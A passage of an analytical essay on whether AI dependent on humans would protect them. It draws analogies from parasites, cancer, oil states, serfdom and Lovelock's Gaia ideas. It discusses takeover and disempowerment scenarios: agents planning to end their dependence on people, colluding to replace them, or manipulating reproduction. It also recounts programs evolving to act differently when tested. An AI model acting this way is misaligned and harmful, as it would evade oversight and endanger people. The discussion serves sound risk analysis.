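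In many species, botanists have found mitochondria that make plants male-sterile in this way. They have also found nuclear genes that spread because they restore pollen. The plant and its mitochondria still need each other completely throughout this conflict, but the mitochondria need the plant's seeds and not its pollen.

Competition between symbionts inside a host is another source of conflict, even when they pass only from parent to offspring. Frank simulated 1,000 hosts whose parasites spread only this way. Each new host received a small sample of its parent's parasites, and the faster-growing ones were more likely to be included. The share of the host's reproduction that the parasites destroyed settled close to 1 − r, where r is the relatedness of the parasites within a host. This share was almost zero when the parasites were identical and about half when r was a half. Larger samples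 and more frequent mutations made the parasites less alike and so increased the harm. Frank notes that mitochondria pass between generations in the same way.

A host can also come to depend on its parasite. In the 1970s the biologist K. W. Jeon studied amoebae that had become infected with bacteria in his laboratory. According to *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution* (Law and Dieckmann, 1998), 93% of amoeba colonies could live without the bacteria at the start. After the two had evolved together, only 7% could live without them, while 82% could live with them. The amoebae had come to need the bacteria without ever doing better than they had before the infection.

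Law and Dieckmann modelled how this could happen, using one species that takes resources from another and a victim that evolves defences which make it less able to live alone. In one run, the victim's population without the exploiter was 4,500 before the two species began to evolve together. Afterwards it was only 212 without the exploiter and 2,531 with it. The exploiter's population rose from 4,500 to 5,482. Both species now did best by staying together and reproducing as a unit, although the victim was much worse off than if they had never met. A victim that could switch off its defences when alone would avoid this outcome.

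An observer who removed either species from the final arrangement would see the other decline, and might conclude that each was benefiting the other. Law and Dieckmann therefore recommend asking separately whether a species depends on its partner and whether it benefits from it. Likewise, people who can no longer manage without a technology aren't necessarily better off than before they adopted it.

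### Cancers that kill the body they need

A cancer usually has no other body to move to, yet it can kill the one it lives in and die with it. An animal's cells descend from a single fertilised egg, so they start out almost genetically identical, and Frank's model predicts very little conflict between them. But mutations accumulate as cells divide. If a mutation makes a cell divide faster than its neighbours, that cell's descendants become more common, and further mutations can speed them up again. The body's eventual death doesn't slow this process, because selection acts only on how well cells are multiplying now.

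Bacterial meningitis may have a similar explanation. The bacteria responsible normally live harmlessly in the nose and throat and spread in droplets. Occasionally some get into the fluid around the brain, where they can kill the host but are unlikely to reach another one. Frank describes two ways this could happen, neither of which would benefit the bacteria in the long run. Mutants that multiply faster may spread within the host, or ordinary bacteria may get there by accident.

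Cancer therefore meets three of the premises of the argument from dependence, because it needs the body, endangers it, and cannot live anywhere else. It does not meet the remaining premise, that the agent knows this, so its need gives it no reason for restraint.

In a few cancers, the tumour cells themselves can move from one animal to another. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes such cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams and mussels. The cells spread during mating in dogs and through bites in Tasmanian devils. The dog cancer has outlived the animal it started in by thousands of years. These cancers still need a supply of hosts but no longer need any particular one, so they are in much the same position as other parasites that spread horizontally.

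Rainey is interested in transmissible cancers because they began as part of the animals they now infect. He points out that a lineage can produce something within itself that then reproduces and evolves on its own, sometimes harming the lineage. He argues that having made AI systems wouldn't protect people from them either.

### Humans and AI as one organism

Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, suggested in 2025 that humans and AI might merge into a single evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces and inherits traits as a whole, so that natural selection acts on it as a whole. They model this on the merger that gave rise to mitochondria. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes their imagined future, in which humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub.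 Rainey and Hochberg point to early signs such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. They find it hard to predict whether such a change would be adaptive, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

Both biologists acknowledge that this is speculative. The evidence about symbionts suggests asking, of any such merger, whether the AI could reproduce without the humans it was attached to. Rainey's 2026 paper describes three routes by which humans and AI might merge, and the answer depends on the route.

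On the first route, AI systems last a long time and change through retraining, but have no offspring. Rainey thinks present-day language models broadly fit this description. They don't reproduce in his sense of the word, so their reproduction doesn't depend on ours. He also considers a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Human reproduction would then depend on the AI, much as Jeon's amoebae came to depend on their bacteria. The AI still wouldn't depend on people having children, so this dependence wouldn't tie its interests to ours.

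On the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, and then form partnerships with humans. Their reproduction would not be tied to human reproduction at first, though a tie might develop if cooperating helped both sides. Rainey expects conflicts that would need policing, sanctions, or the freedom to choose another partner. Like a phage that can infect new cells, an AI lineage that could still spread by other means could do well even if its present human partners did badly.

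Only the third route, in which children inherit AIs from their parents, ties AI's reproduction to ours from the start. In a magazine essay, Rainey (2023) imagines a rule requiring the contents of parents' AI systems to be copied to devices for their children when they have them. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information. If AIs could reach the next generation only in this way, an AI that reduced its family's chances of having children would leave fewer copies of itself.

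An experiment with two phages shows how strong such a tie can become. Joel Sachs and Bull forced f1 and another phage, IKe, to share bacterial cells for 50 rounds, in conditions where a phage that entered a cell alone would die. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* reports that sharing harmed both phages at first, but by the end f1 was making 50 times as many copies of itself and IKe 1,000 times as many. A single protein shell often contained the DNA of both. According to Zimmer, by about the twentieth round IKe could no longer make its own shell and was using f1's.

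Rainey similarly expects that humans and their inherited AIs would come to depend on each other so much that nobody would need to enforce the rule. But the rule would have to hold until then, and in the phages' case experimenters enforced it. Software can be copied to an unrelated person's device in moments, and a version that spread this way as well as through families would soon outnumber those that didn't. Breaking the rule would be easy and profitable, so someone would have to watch for violations for several human generations.

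Even if the rule held, it would protect people's reproduction more reliably than anything else about them. Selection would favour an AI that persuaded its owners to have more children than they wanted, because that AI would leave more copies.

Rainey also discusses businesses, which seem a more likely setting than families. If a company stored its routines, training methods and decision procedures in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work there. The new company would inherit traits from the old one, and competition between companies would favour systems that produced successful copies. Rainey expects such companies to keep and train people according to how well they follow the AI's decisions. These systems would need workers, but could replace them with people from outside. In the virulence model, this corresponds to a parasite with plenty of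 uninfected hosts, a condition under which Cressler and colleagues expect horizontal transmission and higher virulence to evolve.

Rainey and Hochberg differ somewhat in how worrying they find a merger. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that it would not necessarily be threatening, since many of the great transitions in life's history involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms. Rainey worries that humans might end up in the position of mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but lost most of their genes and came under the control of its nucleus. The two views are compatible, because a stable organism can have parts with very little freedom. Mitochondria have survived for an extremely long time, but people who hope to keep running their own lives would not want to be in that position.

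### What foresight changes

So far the comparison has treated an AI as something that natural selection shapes, but a capable agent would differ importantly from a virus because it could foresee the consequences of its actions, which natural selection can't do. The biologist Paul Ewald, quoted in Biology as Poetry's *Parasite's Dilemma*, explains that selection can't favour long-term stability if the variants that win in the short term upset it.

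Foresight makes agents somewhat safer than parasites. If a tumour could understand its position and cared about its future, it would stop growing before it killed the patient. An AI that needed people would similarly have a reason to keep them alive, even if harming them brought a short-term gain. Cancers kill the bodies they need, but this is therefore weak evidence that a capable agent would kill the people it needs.

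But an agent that understands its dependence can also plan to end it, which a mitochondrion cannot do. Selection can remove dependence only through steps that each do well enough at the time to spread or persist. If a bacterium used resources to become independent a thousand generations later, its rivals would outcompete it long before then. The robots in the earlier example took ten years to repay the cost of installing them. Selection would tend to eliminate anything that made such an investment, because it would be worse off for most of that time, but a patient agent could make the investment and wait.

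Foresight also allows restraint to disappear faster. A virus that has evolved to be mild stays mild until more harmful mutants appear and take over. Five passages from plant to plant did not make cucumber mosaic virus noticeably more harmful. An agent with foresight that spared people only because it needed them could stop as soon as it no longer did, like the landlord who turned off the heating. In this respect, evolved mildness is more like a value than an interest, so a long history of peaceful partnership is better evidence about a symbiont's future behaviour than about such an agent's.

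Foresight alone wouldn't stop several agents from overusing people they all depended on, as rival strains of a virus overuse a host. Unlike viruses, the agents could agree to hold back, but they could also agree to pool the resources needed to replace the people.

Selection might also act on AI systems, whether or not they can plan. If people or machines copy the systems that perform best and discard the rest, traits that lead to more copies will become more common, even if nobody intends it. Rainey's 2023 essay describes how hard this can be to control, even in very simple programs. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He moved each mutant to a separate test environment, measured its speed, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Before long, mutants appeared that paused in the test environment,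 then copied themselves quickly once he returned them to the main population. Ofria then varied the test environment at random, but the programs evolved a way round that too. They did this without understanding the test, and an agent that understood its purpose could have passed it on the first attempt.

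## States that need their people, and states that do not

A state is far more powerful than any of its subjects, and it doesn't breathe or age, so it lacks the physical needs that might restrain an enhanced human. But every state so far has needed people to pay taxes, work and fight. The history of how rulers treated people as this need grew or shrank is probably our best record of a powerful agent depending on humans. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a state is itself made up of people, and its officials can refuse orders they think are wrong.

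States have sometimes given their people a great deal because they needed them. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in public education and the rule of law, and this helped turn both into democracies after two generations.

If need explains this generosity, a government that finds another source of income should have less reason to please its people. Many governments get such income from oil.

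### Rulers who live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, with little work by its own people. The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya have at times received more than half their revenue this way. Oil fields employ few workers, so a ruler who controls them can leave most of the population untaxed.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil wealth could keep a ruler in power. People who pay little tax may have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends it. The ruler can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, prevent independent organisations from forming, or hire more soldiers and police. And a country can grow rich on oil without moving its people into the skilled jobs that would give them some bargaining power.

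Ross tested the link between oil and autocracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested how well its fuel exports predicted its score five years later. He controlled for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 1.5 points.

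Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food did not. This fits the argument, since farming employs far more people than mining and its profits mostly go to private owners. Oil also seemed to do more damage in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that a country of 20 million people that found oil worth $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points in five years if its average income had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

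The evidence about why oil has this effect is weaker. When Ross added taxation to the model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%, and when he added government spending instead, it shrank by 7%. A reduced need for taxpayers therefore seems to explain only a modest part of this effect, and Ross calls these tests suggestive.

Kuwait might also be less democratic than other countries for reasons older than its oil industry. Researchers can deal with this with a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect in such a model.

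Haber and Menaldo (2011) based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this kind of comparison. Using fixed-effects models and data going back to 1800, they found no evidence that oil wealth made countries less democratic. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight had suffered politically as a result.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo had combined two very different periods. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Before 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries producing less than $100 worth of oil per person a year became democratic at more than twice the rate of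 the others. With the cutoff at $500, the countries below it did so at five times the rate of those above.

Andersen and Ross found the change in fixed-effects models too, whichever year between 1982 and 1990 they used as the break. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had no comparison group. Most of these countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress. Ross was partly defending his own earlier finding, but the timing supports him, because oil began to matter politically soon after rulers began to receive revenue from it.

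Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that researchers may be further from agreement about oil's political effects than a decade earlier. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* combined existing studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied by region and kind of institution. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compared countries with estimates of how they would have developed without the oil, and found that democracy was 8% lower on average after discoveries peaked. However, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they ignored the democratic institutions a country already had.

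Guyana is a recent test. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now supplies over 37% of the government's revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused for five months to give up power. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats and other informed people. They blamed winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and parties with little commitment to democracy, rather than oil. Both problems are older than the oil, since one Guyanese leader seized power in 1968 and a president suspended parliament in 2014 to avoid a no-confidence vote. But Guyana has received large oil revenues for only a few years, so it is too soon to know how they will affect the country.

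Oil probably helps autocrats keep power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, similarly see no consensus on whether a general resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil money lets autocrats pay off or repress their opponents.

Not all of these autocrats have left their people poor. Citizens of the richer Gulf monarchies receive free healthcare, subsidies and government jobs, although they have little say in how they are governed. One reason rulers provide these benefits is that even a ruler with enough oil money to do without taxpayers still needs guards and could face a revolt. Oil states are therefore only a partial test of what happens when a state stops needing its people.

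### Why scarce workers can end up as serfs

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that scarce labour can make people less free, even though it makes them more needed. He observed that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. If good land is free for the taking, peasants can farm for themselves, and they won't work for a landowner for less than they could earn that way. A landowner can then live off their labour only if the government stops the peasants from leaving.

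Suppose a peasant produces 100 a year and can survive on 30. The lord can either pay the going wage or give the peasant 30 and spend something on force.

| Situation | Going wage | Cost of force | Lord's gain from hiring | Lord's gain from force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many peasants | 35 | 20 | 65 | 50 |
| Few peasants, nowhere to run | 70 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Few peasants, towns that shelter runaways | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

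When there are many peasants, the lord hires them for 35, because force would cost more than it saved. When peasants are scarce and cannot escape, he uses force and they get 30, so scarcity leaves them poorer as well as unfree. When they are scarce but can escape to a town, he has to pay them 70, even though he needs them no more than when they could not escape.

Domar's main example was Russia. In the sixteenth century its conquests opened large areas to the south and east, and peasants left the centre of the country to settle there. The government relied on cavalrymen who lived off the peasants on their estates, so it gradually restricted the peasants' right to move. A law code of 1649 completed the process by allowing landowners to recover runaways however long ago they had fled.

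The Black Death created a similar scarcity across much of Europe, killing perhaps a third to a half of the population between 1347 and 1351. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but landlords competed for workers and often ignored the law. Wages rose, and by about 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared. Further east, lords instead made peasants do more unpaid work over the next two centuries. A Polish law of 1520 required peasants to work at least one day a week on their lord's land without pay, and many later owed three days or more.

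Labour scarcity alone can't explain both outcomes. Domar recognised that England was a problem for his hypothesis, and thought serfdom also required a government willing to impose it. Robert Brenner, in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), put more weight on the peasants' ability to resist. Western villagers had long acted together against their lords, whereas many eastern villages had begun as settlements under a lord's direction and were less able to resist. Towns mattered too, because in parts of Germany a serf who lived in one for a year and a day became free by custom. Eastern serfdom developed so long after the plague that other causes, such as growing grain exports to the west, must also have contributed.

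*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer chooses how hard the worker should work, what to pay if the work succeeds, how to punish failure, and how much to spend on force. Force makes refusing the job worse for the worker, so the employer can offer less. If the work succeeds with probability *a*, using force to cut the promised wage by one unit saves the employer *a* units in wages on average.

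Force is therefore worth more when workers work harder, because the employer has to pay them more often. When the price of grain rises, the employer wants more effort, and so more force. A better alternative for the worker makes effort more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it and has less to gain from force.

A plague makes grain more expensive and also gives the surviving workers better alternatives. In the model, coercion increases only if the direct effect on the price is greater than the direct effect on the alternatives. The economist's answer agrees fairly well with the historian's, because towns and rival lords gave workers in the west better alternatives.

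The Gulf states show that a state can need people and still treat them badly. Migrants do much of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and these countries need their labour far more than that of their own citizens. But the sponsorship system, known as kafala, has tied migrants' right to stay to a particular employer, who for many years could stop them from changing jobs. Citizens contribute much less to the economy but live far better. Bargaining power depends on being able to make the other side worse off by refusing, and people whom a state badly needs may not be able to refuse.

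### What would happen if AI replaced the people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier argument to AI. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then to replace more senior people. Once AI can do almost any job, anyone with enough money can buy results without persuading talented people to work for them. Governments would get their revenue from AI companies instead of from wages. Neither companies nor governments would then gain much from educating ordinary people or keeping them healthy, so both would invest less in them, as many rulers of oil-rich states have.

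In this account, powerful people keep their power but lose their reasons to look after everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that could eventually take power from even them.

Kulveit and his coauthors argue that markets and governments serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and boycotting companies. These institutions also need human work and judgement to function, which gives people some influence even when they aren't trying to have it. The authors think the second reason may matter more, though it's easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

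If AI did the work, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken. A strike by people whom nobody employs achieves little, and so does a boycott by people with no money. Competition would drive the change, since a company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so would fall behind other countries. People as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

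AI could also replace more of what a state needs from its people than oil can. A ruler can hire soldiers with oil money, but the soldiers have families and opinions that may lead them to disobey. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd joined the crowds that their officers had ordered them to shoot, and the tsar fell within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that automated police and armies would remove this danger for a government, and that AI surveillance could let it stop a protest before it began. Officials and judges can refuse to apply an order they find outrageous, but AI could take over much of their work too.

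### Votes, laws, shares and Norway

People could still vote in a state that no longer needed them, but the vote might protect them less than it does now. Democracies spend huge sums on pensioners, most of whom don't work or fight, so a state can support people it doesn't individually need. Pensioners, though, share the vote with workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they live under institutions that developed while states needed most of their citizens. Kulveit and his coauthors expect that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for working out what the law was. A government that no longer needed its citizens would also lose less by taking away their rights.

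Laws might protect people in the meantime, especially constitutional and property rights. But someone has to enforce them, and until now human judges and police have done that. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that laws written and interpreted by AI might become too complicated for people to use without AI. Law can probably slow the loss of influence considerably, but the people in power still need a reason to obey it.

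Owning capital looks more promising, because it could give people an income without work. Workers now receive about 60% of GDP in the United States, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. If everyone owned shares in the companies that ran AI, wages could disappear without making people poor. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of total income fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much income as before.

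But they would also face competitors with four times as much to spend, whether AI systems or institutions that no longer answered to people. Kulveit and his coauthors call this relative disempowerment. They think it could become absolute if AI bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford necessities such as food, even if entertainment was cheap.

A government could also tax AI companies and give everyone an income. The same authors reply that this solves the economic problem by making people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. The state would no longer need productive citizens for tax revenue, and it could threaten to withhold the income from people who have no other.

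Norway seems to show that a democracy can survive such a change. It has exported oil for decades and remained democratic. Swenson and Schmoll describe consolidated democracies like it as immune to the curse. Drago and Laine accept the example and attribute Norway's success to the strong institutions it had before it found oil. On this view, countries could prepare for AI by strengthening their institutions.

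But Norway never stopped needing its people. In 1995, according to Ross, fuel exports were about 13% of its GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes, and Norwegians staff the army and the courts. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but much weaker evidence about a country, so far hypothetical, where machines have taken over nearly all the work.

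*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes an assumption shared by *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress could be interrupted because AI would not replace all workers at once. If office workers lost their jobs while the state still relied on human soldiers, engineers and electricians, those people could object on the office workers' behalf and might force the government to slow down.

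Kulveit and his coauthors expect the companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They also expect governments to fear falling behind other countries. These pressures are real, but they don't show that resistance must fail. The tobacco industry eventually lost many of its fights over regulation, although it hadn't made its opponents unemployable, as AI might.

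### Being needed and being able to refuse

Being needed has kept populations alive fairly reliably, because a state without workers or soldiers would collapse or be conquered by a neighbour. But it hasn't protected every individual. Mao could let villagers starve because hundreds of millions of other people remained. Caribbean sugar planters needed enslaved workers but often worked them to death, because for a long time they could buy replacements.

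Being needed has brought people welfare and freedom mainly where they could leave, withhold their work or organise. English peasants after the plague could move to another lord, while Russian serfs after 1649 legally could not, although their lords depended on them just as much. Organised people can win concessions even from a ruler who has little economic use for them. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. He spent oil money on roads, clinics and schools there, partly to win over the rebels and their supporters.

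Full automation would end the first two kinds of bargaining power. Leaving one lord helped an English peasant only because another lord wanted workers, and withholding work matters only if somebody wants the work done. People whom no employer or government needed could still organise and revolt, as the rebels in Dhofar did, but they might face an army that did not need human soldiers.

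## Whether machines need a cool, living Earth

Even if a government replaced its workers and soldiers with machines, those machines would still share a planet with its people. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, thought that this would protect people. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that the AI of the time would develop into entirely electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, far cleverer than us. He expected them to look after living things because they would need a cool Earth as much as we do.

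### Lovelock's argument

The Sun slowly gets brighter as it ages. *our cyborg progeny*, a London Review of Books review of *Novacene*, quotes Lovelock's estimate that the Sun's output has risen by 20% in 3.5 billion years. He thought this should have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and set off a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warm seas give off water vapour that traps heat and so produces more vapour. Lovelock credited living things with preventing this. Plants and algae take carbon dioxide out of the air, and the shells of tiny sea creatures lock it away in chalk and limestone.

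This is the best-known part of the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. According to the hypothesis, living things, air, oceans and rocks form a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. Many scientists objected that plants and microbes can't plan anything, including a climate. In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson, an atmospheric scientist, responded with a computer model called Daisyworld, which Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* credits with persuading some doubters.

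Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with black daisies, white daisies and a sun that slowly brightens. While the planet is cold, black daisies do better because they absorb heat, and as they spread they warm the planet. When it gets hot, white daisies do better because they reflect light and stay cooler, and as they spread they cool the planet.

The effect can be large. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs. Suppose a planet of bare ground reflects half the light it receives and has a temperature of 27°C, or 300 kelvin. If its sun became 30% brighter, its temperature would rise to 300 × 1.3^(1/4), which is about 320 kelvin, or 47°C. Now suppose white daisies, which reflect three quarters of the light, cover 60% of the ground. The planet then reflects 65% of the light instead of 50%, and its temperature under the same brighter sun falls to about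 20°C. The daisies do this unintentionally, because the white colour that keeps each daisy cool also cools the planet slightly.

Lovelock then argued that machines also need a cool Earth. In an extract in *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he puts the upper temperature limit for both organic and electronic life on Earth close to 50°C. The cyborgs would therefore have to keep the planet well below that, and they would realise that living things were the means available. He writes in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020) that "Gaia will keep the peace," and he concluded that the cyborgs would want to keep us as collaborators and that a war between humans and machines was very unlikely.

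### A cool planet, living things and people

Lovelock makes three claims, each harder to defend than the one before: machines need a cool planet, they therefore need living things, and they therefore need people.

Plants, algae and microbes do most of the cooling, and people are currently warming the planet. The London Review of Books' reviewer says it is not at all clear that Gaia needs humans to control the climate. Lovelock partly answered this in BBC Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, saying that we contribute more through intelligence than through metabolism. But he also expected the cyborgs to think about 10,000 times faster than we do, so they probably wouldn't need our intelligence.

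Lovelock seems to have half accepted this. He suggested that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants, and The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* mentions that people might become pets and playthings. A pet is safe because its owner likes it, not because its owner needs it. An exhibition would also require only a few people, who wouldn't choose where they lived.

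The machines might not need plants either. Lovelock himself proposed that they could cover large areas with mirrors to reduce the heat the Earth absorbs. By his figures, the Sun brightened by about 1% every 175 million years, so mirrors that reflected away 1% of its light would offset the brightening for roughly that long. A cruder method would be to put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991, cooling the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Some cooling would continue even on a dead planet, because rocks absorb carbon dioxide as they weather, although plants and microbes speed this up.

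The scientific doubts about Gaia make a substitute look more attractive. Watson later moved away from the idea that any living planet regulates its climate, and suggested that complex creatures could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay fairly stable, so it is no surprise that we find ourselves on one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that where living things help keep the planet habitable, they do so as a lucky by-product. If either is right, any climate regulation the living Earth provides is undesigned and might stop, so an agent that could control the temperature with mirrors would have good reason to build them as a backup.

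The brightening of the Sun is also a very distant threat. Lovelock expected the Earth to stay habitable for organic life for several hundred million years, and Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes more recent research in which land plants last longer than earlier studies had predicted. For a being that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, 300 million years would feel like 3 trillion. In an interview for Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Lovelock said that cyborgs might not worry about anything so far away. He was thinking of a nearer danger too, that an asteroid or an enormous eruption could kill so much of the living world that the cooling failed, and a planet that was already warm would be less likely to recover. But this is mostly a reason for machines to have some way of cooling the planet that would survive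 such a disaster.

Lovelock never claimed that the need would last. In the Nautilus extract, he writes that the inorganic beings will need the organic world "initially at least". *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) describes Lovelock's idea that the cyborgs might later replace green plants with photovoltaic ones, and fruit trees with trees that grow batteries. Oxygen levels would then collapse and the sky would turn brown. Lovelock thought organic Gaia would probably die in the end, and that the cyborgs would mourn us about as much as we mourn our ancestor species.

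Daisyworld helps explain how a planet could stay well regulated while everything on it died out. The daisies keep their planet at a temperature that suits them, and if machines took over the regulating, they would likewise keep the planet in a condition that suited them. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* notes that Lovelock makes the same point late in the book, where he writes that self-regulation would no longer serve our kind of biosphere alone.

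### What heat, water and air do to hardware

The more closely the machines' preferences matched people's own, the more they would protect people. Lovelock believed the match was almost exact, at least for heat. His temperature figure for living tissue came partly from wartime research in which he and a colleague burned themselves, because he couldn't bear to burn rabbits. In *Gaia's Fever*, he recalls that a copper rod at 50°C burned the skin in a minute and one at 60°C in a second, while anything below 50°C caused no burn within five minutes.

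His figure for machines, about 47°C, is a different kind of limit because it applies to the average temperature of the whole planet, which is now about 15°C. He accepted that electronic life might in theory survive 200°C, but claimed that an ocean planet could never settle at that temperature. Once its average passed about 47°C, he argued, it would develop an atmosphere of corrosive steam and go on to become like Venus. Local temperatures can pass 47°C without starting this process, as when Port Augusta in Australia reached 49.5°C in January 2019.

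Manufacturers usually rate commercial chips for surroundings of up to 70°C, and some military and automotive chips for up to 125°C. NASA engineers have run experimental silicon carbide circuits for weeks at the temperature of Venus's surface. People tolerate much less heat, especially in humid air, where sweat evaporates poorly. Physiologists long put the limit for a healthy person at about 35°C in fully saturated air, but in laboratory tests even young adults began to overheat at about 31°C. Some plants tolerate more heat than people do. The most heat-tolerant one mentioned on Centauri Dreams is a grass that, with the help of a fungus, grows on geothermally heated ground at up to 65°C.

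| What has to survive | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|
| A person in saturated air | 31 to 35°C |
| The most heat-tolerant land plant | 65°C |
| An ordinary commercial chip | 70°C |
| A hardened silicon chip | 125°C |
| Experimental silicon carbide circuits | 460°C |

A humid place between 35°C and 70°C can therefore be deadly to people but acceptable for computers. If machines took Lovelock's warnings seriously, they would keep the Earth's average temperature well below 47°C. He guessed that the point of no return might be as low as 30°C, so they might choose 25°C to be safe. At that average, which is 10 degrees warmer than today's, people in much of the tropics would regularly die if they went outdoors.

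Machines benefit somewhat from the cold, because hot chips waste more power and wear out sooner, and cooling them takes energy. But the cheapest way to cool a computer is to cool the room it is in, and companies already run data centres in deserts. For machines, air conditioning is a substitute for a cool planet. People can use it too, but they also need farms, and the world's wheat fields can't be air-conditioned.

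Water and oxygen are even weaker candidates for shared needs. Lovelock called oxygen a nuisance to cyborgs and thought the Earth had far too much water for their comfort. The engineering evidence mostly supports him. Moisture corrodes metal contacts and lets current leak between them, and salt makes both problems worse. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept more than 800 servers on the seabed off Orkney in a sealed steel cylinder full of dry nitrogen. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. The engineers suspected that it helped to have no oxygen, no humidity and no people bumping into things.

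Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and chip factories wash their wafers with large quantities of purified water. But a machine economy could meet these needs with a reservoir, and would have little use for rain on farmland.

Machines could also leave the planet's surface, and nothing in physics seems to rule this out. A computer in orbit has no air around it to carry heat away, so it has to radiate the heat into space. A flat panel at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a data centre that used a billion watts would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of panel. That is a lot to launch, but the solar panels that powered the data centre would be several times larger.

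Data centres in orbit are still mostly at the planning stage. Starcloud, a start-up, put a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data-centre chips into orbit in November 2025. SpaceX applied to American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Companies are interested mostly because sunlight in orbit is steady and power on the ground is scarce. If these projects succeeded, they would show that computers don't need a living planet to operate, though people on Earth would still have to build and launch them.

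### Substrate-needs convergence

Lovelock thought that machines' physical needs would keep them friendly. The philosopher Forrest Landry draws the opposite conclusion from the same starting point, and two of his followers, Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo, have tried to explain why. They call the theory substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the physical material an agent is made of or runs on. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to machine systems that can maintain themselves completely, and argues that no such system could be compatible with biological life, even in principle.

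Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps, which come to roughly this:

1. No system can predict or check every effect that its own parts have on the world, however intelligent it is.
2. A self-sufficient AI must keep repairing, replacing and altering its parts, so some of them will come to behave in ways it didn't intend.
3. If a part's effects happen to help it persist and multiply, there will be more parts like it.
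4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
5. The conditions that machinery needs are deadly to living things, and machinery can outcompete them.
6. So the AI will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever it wanted at the beginning.

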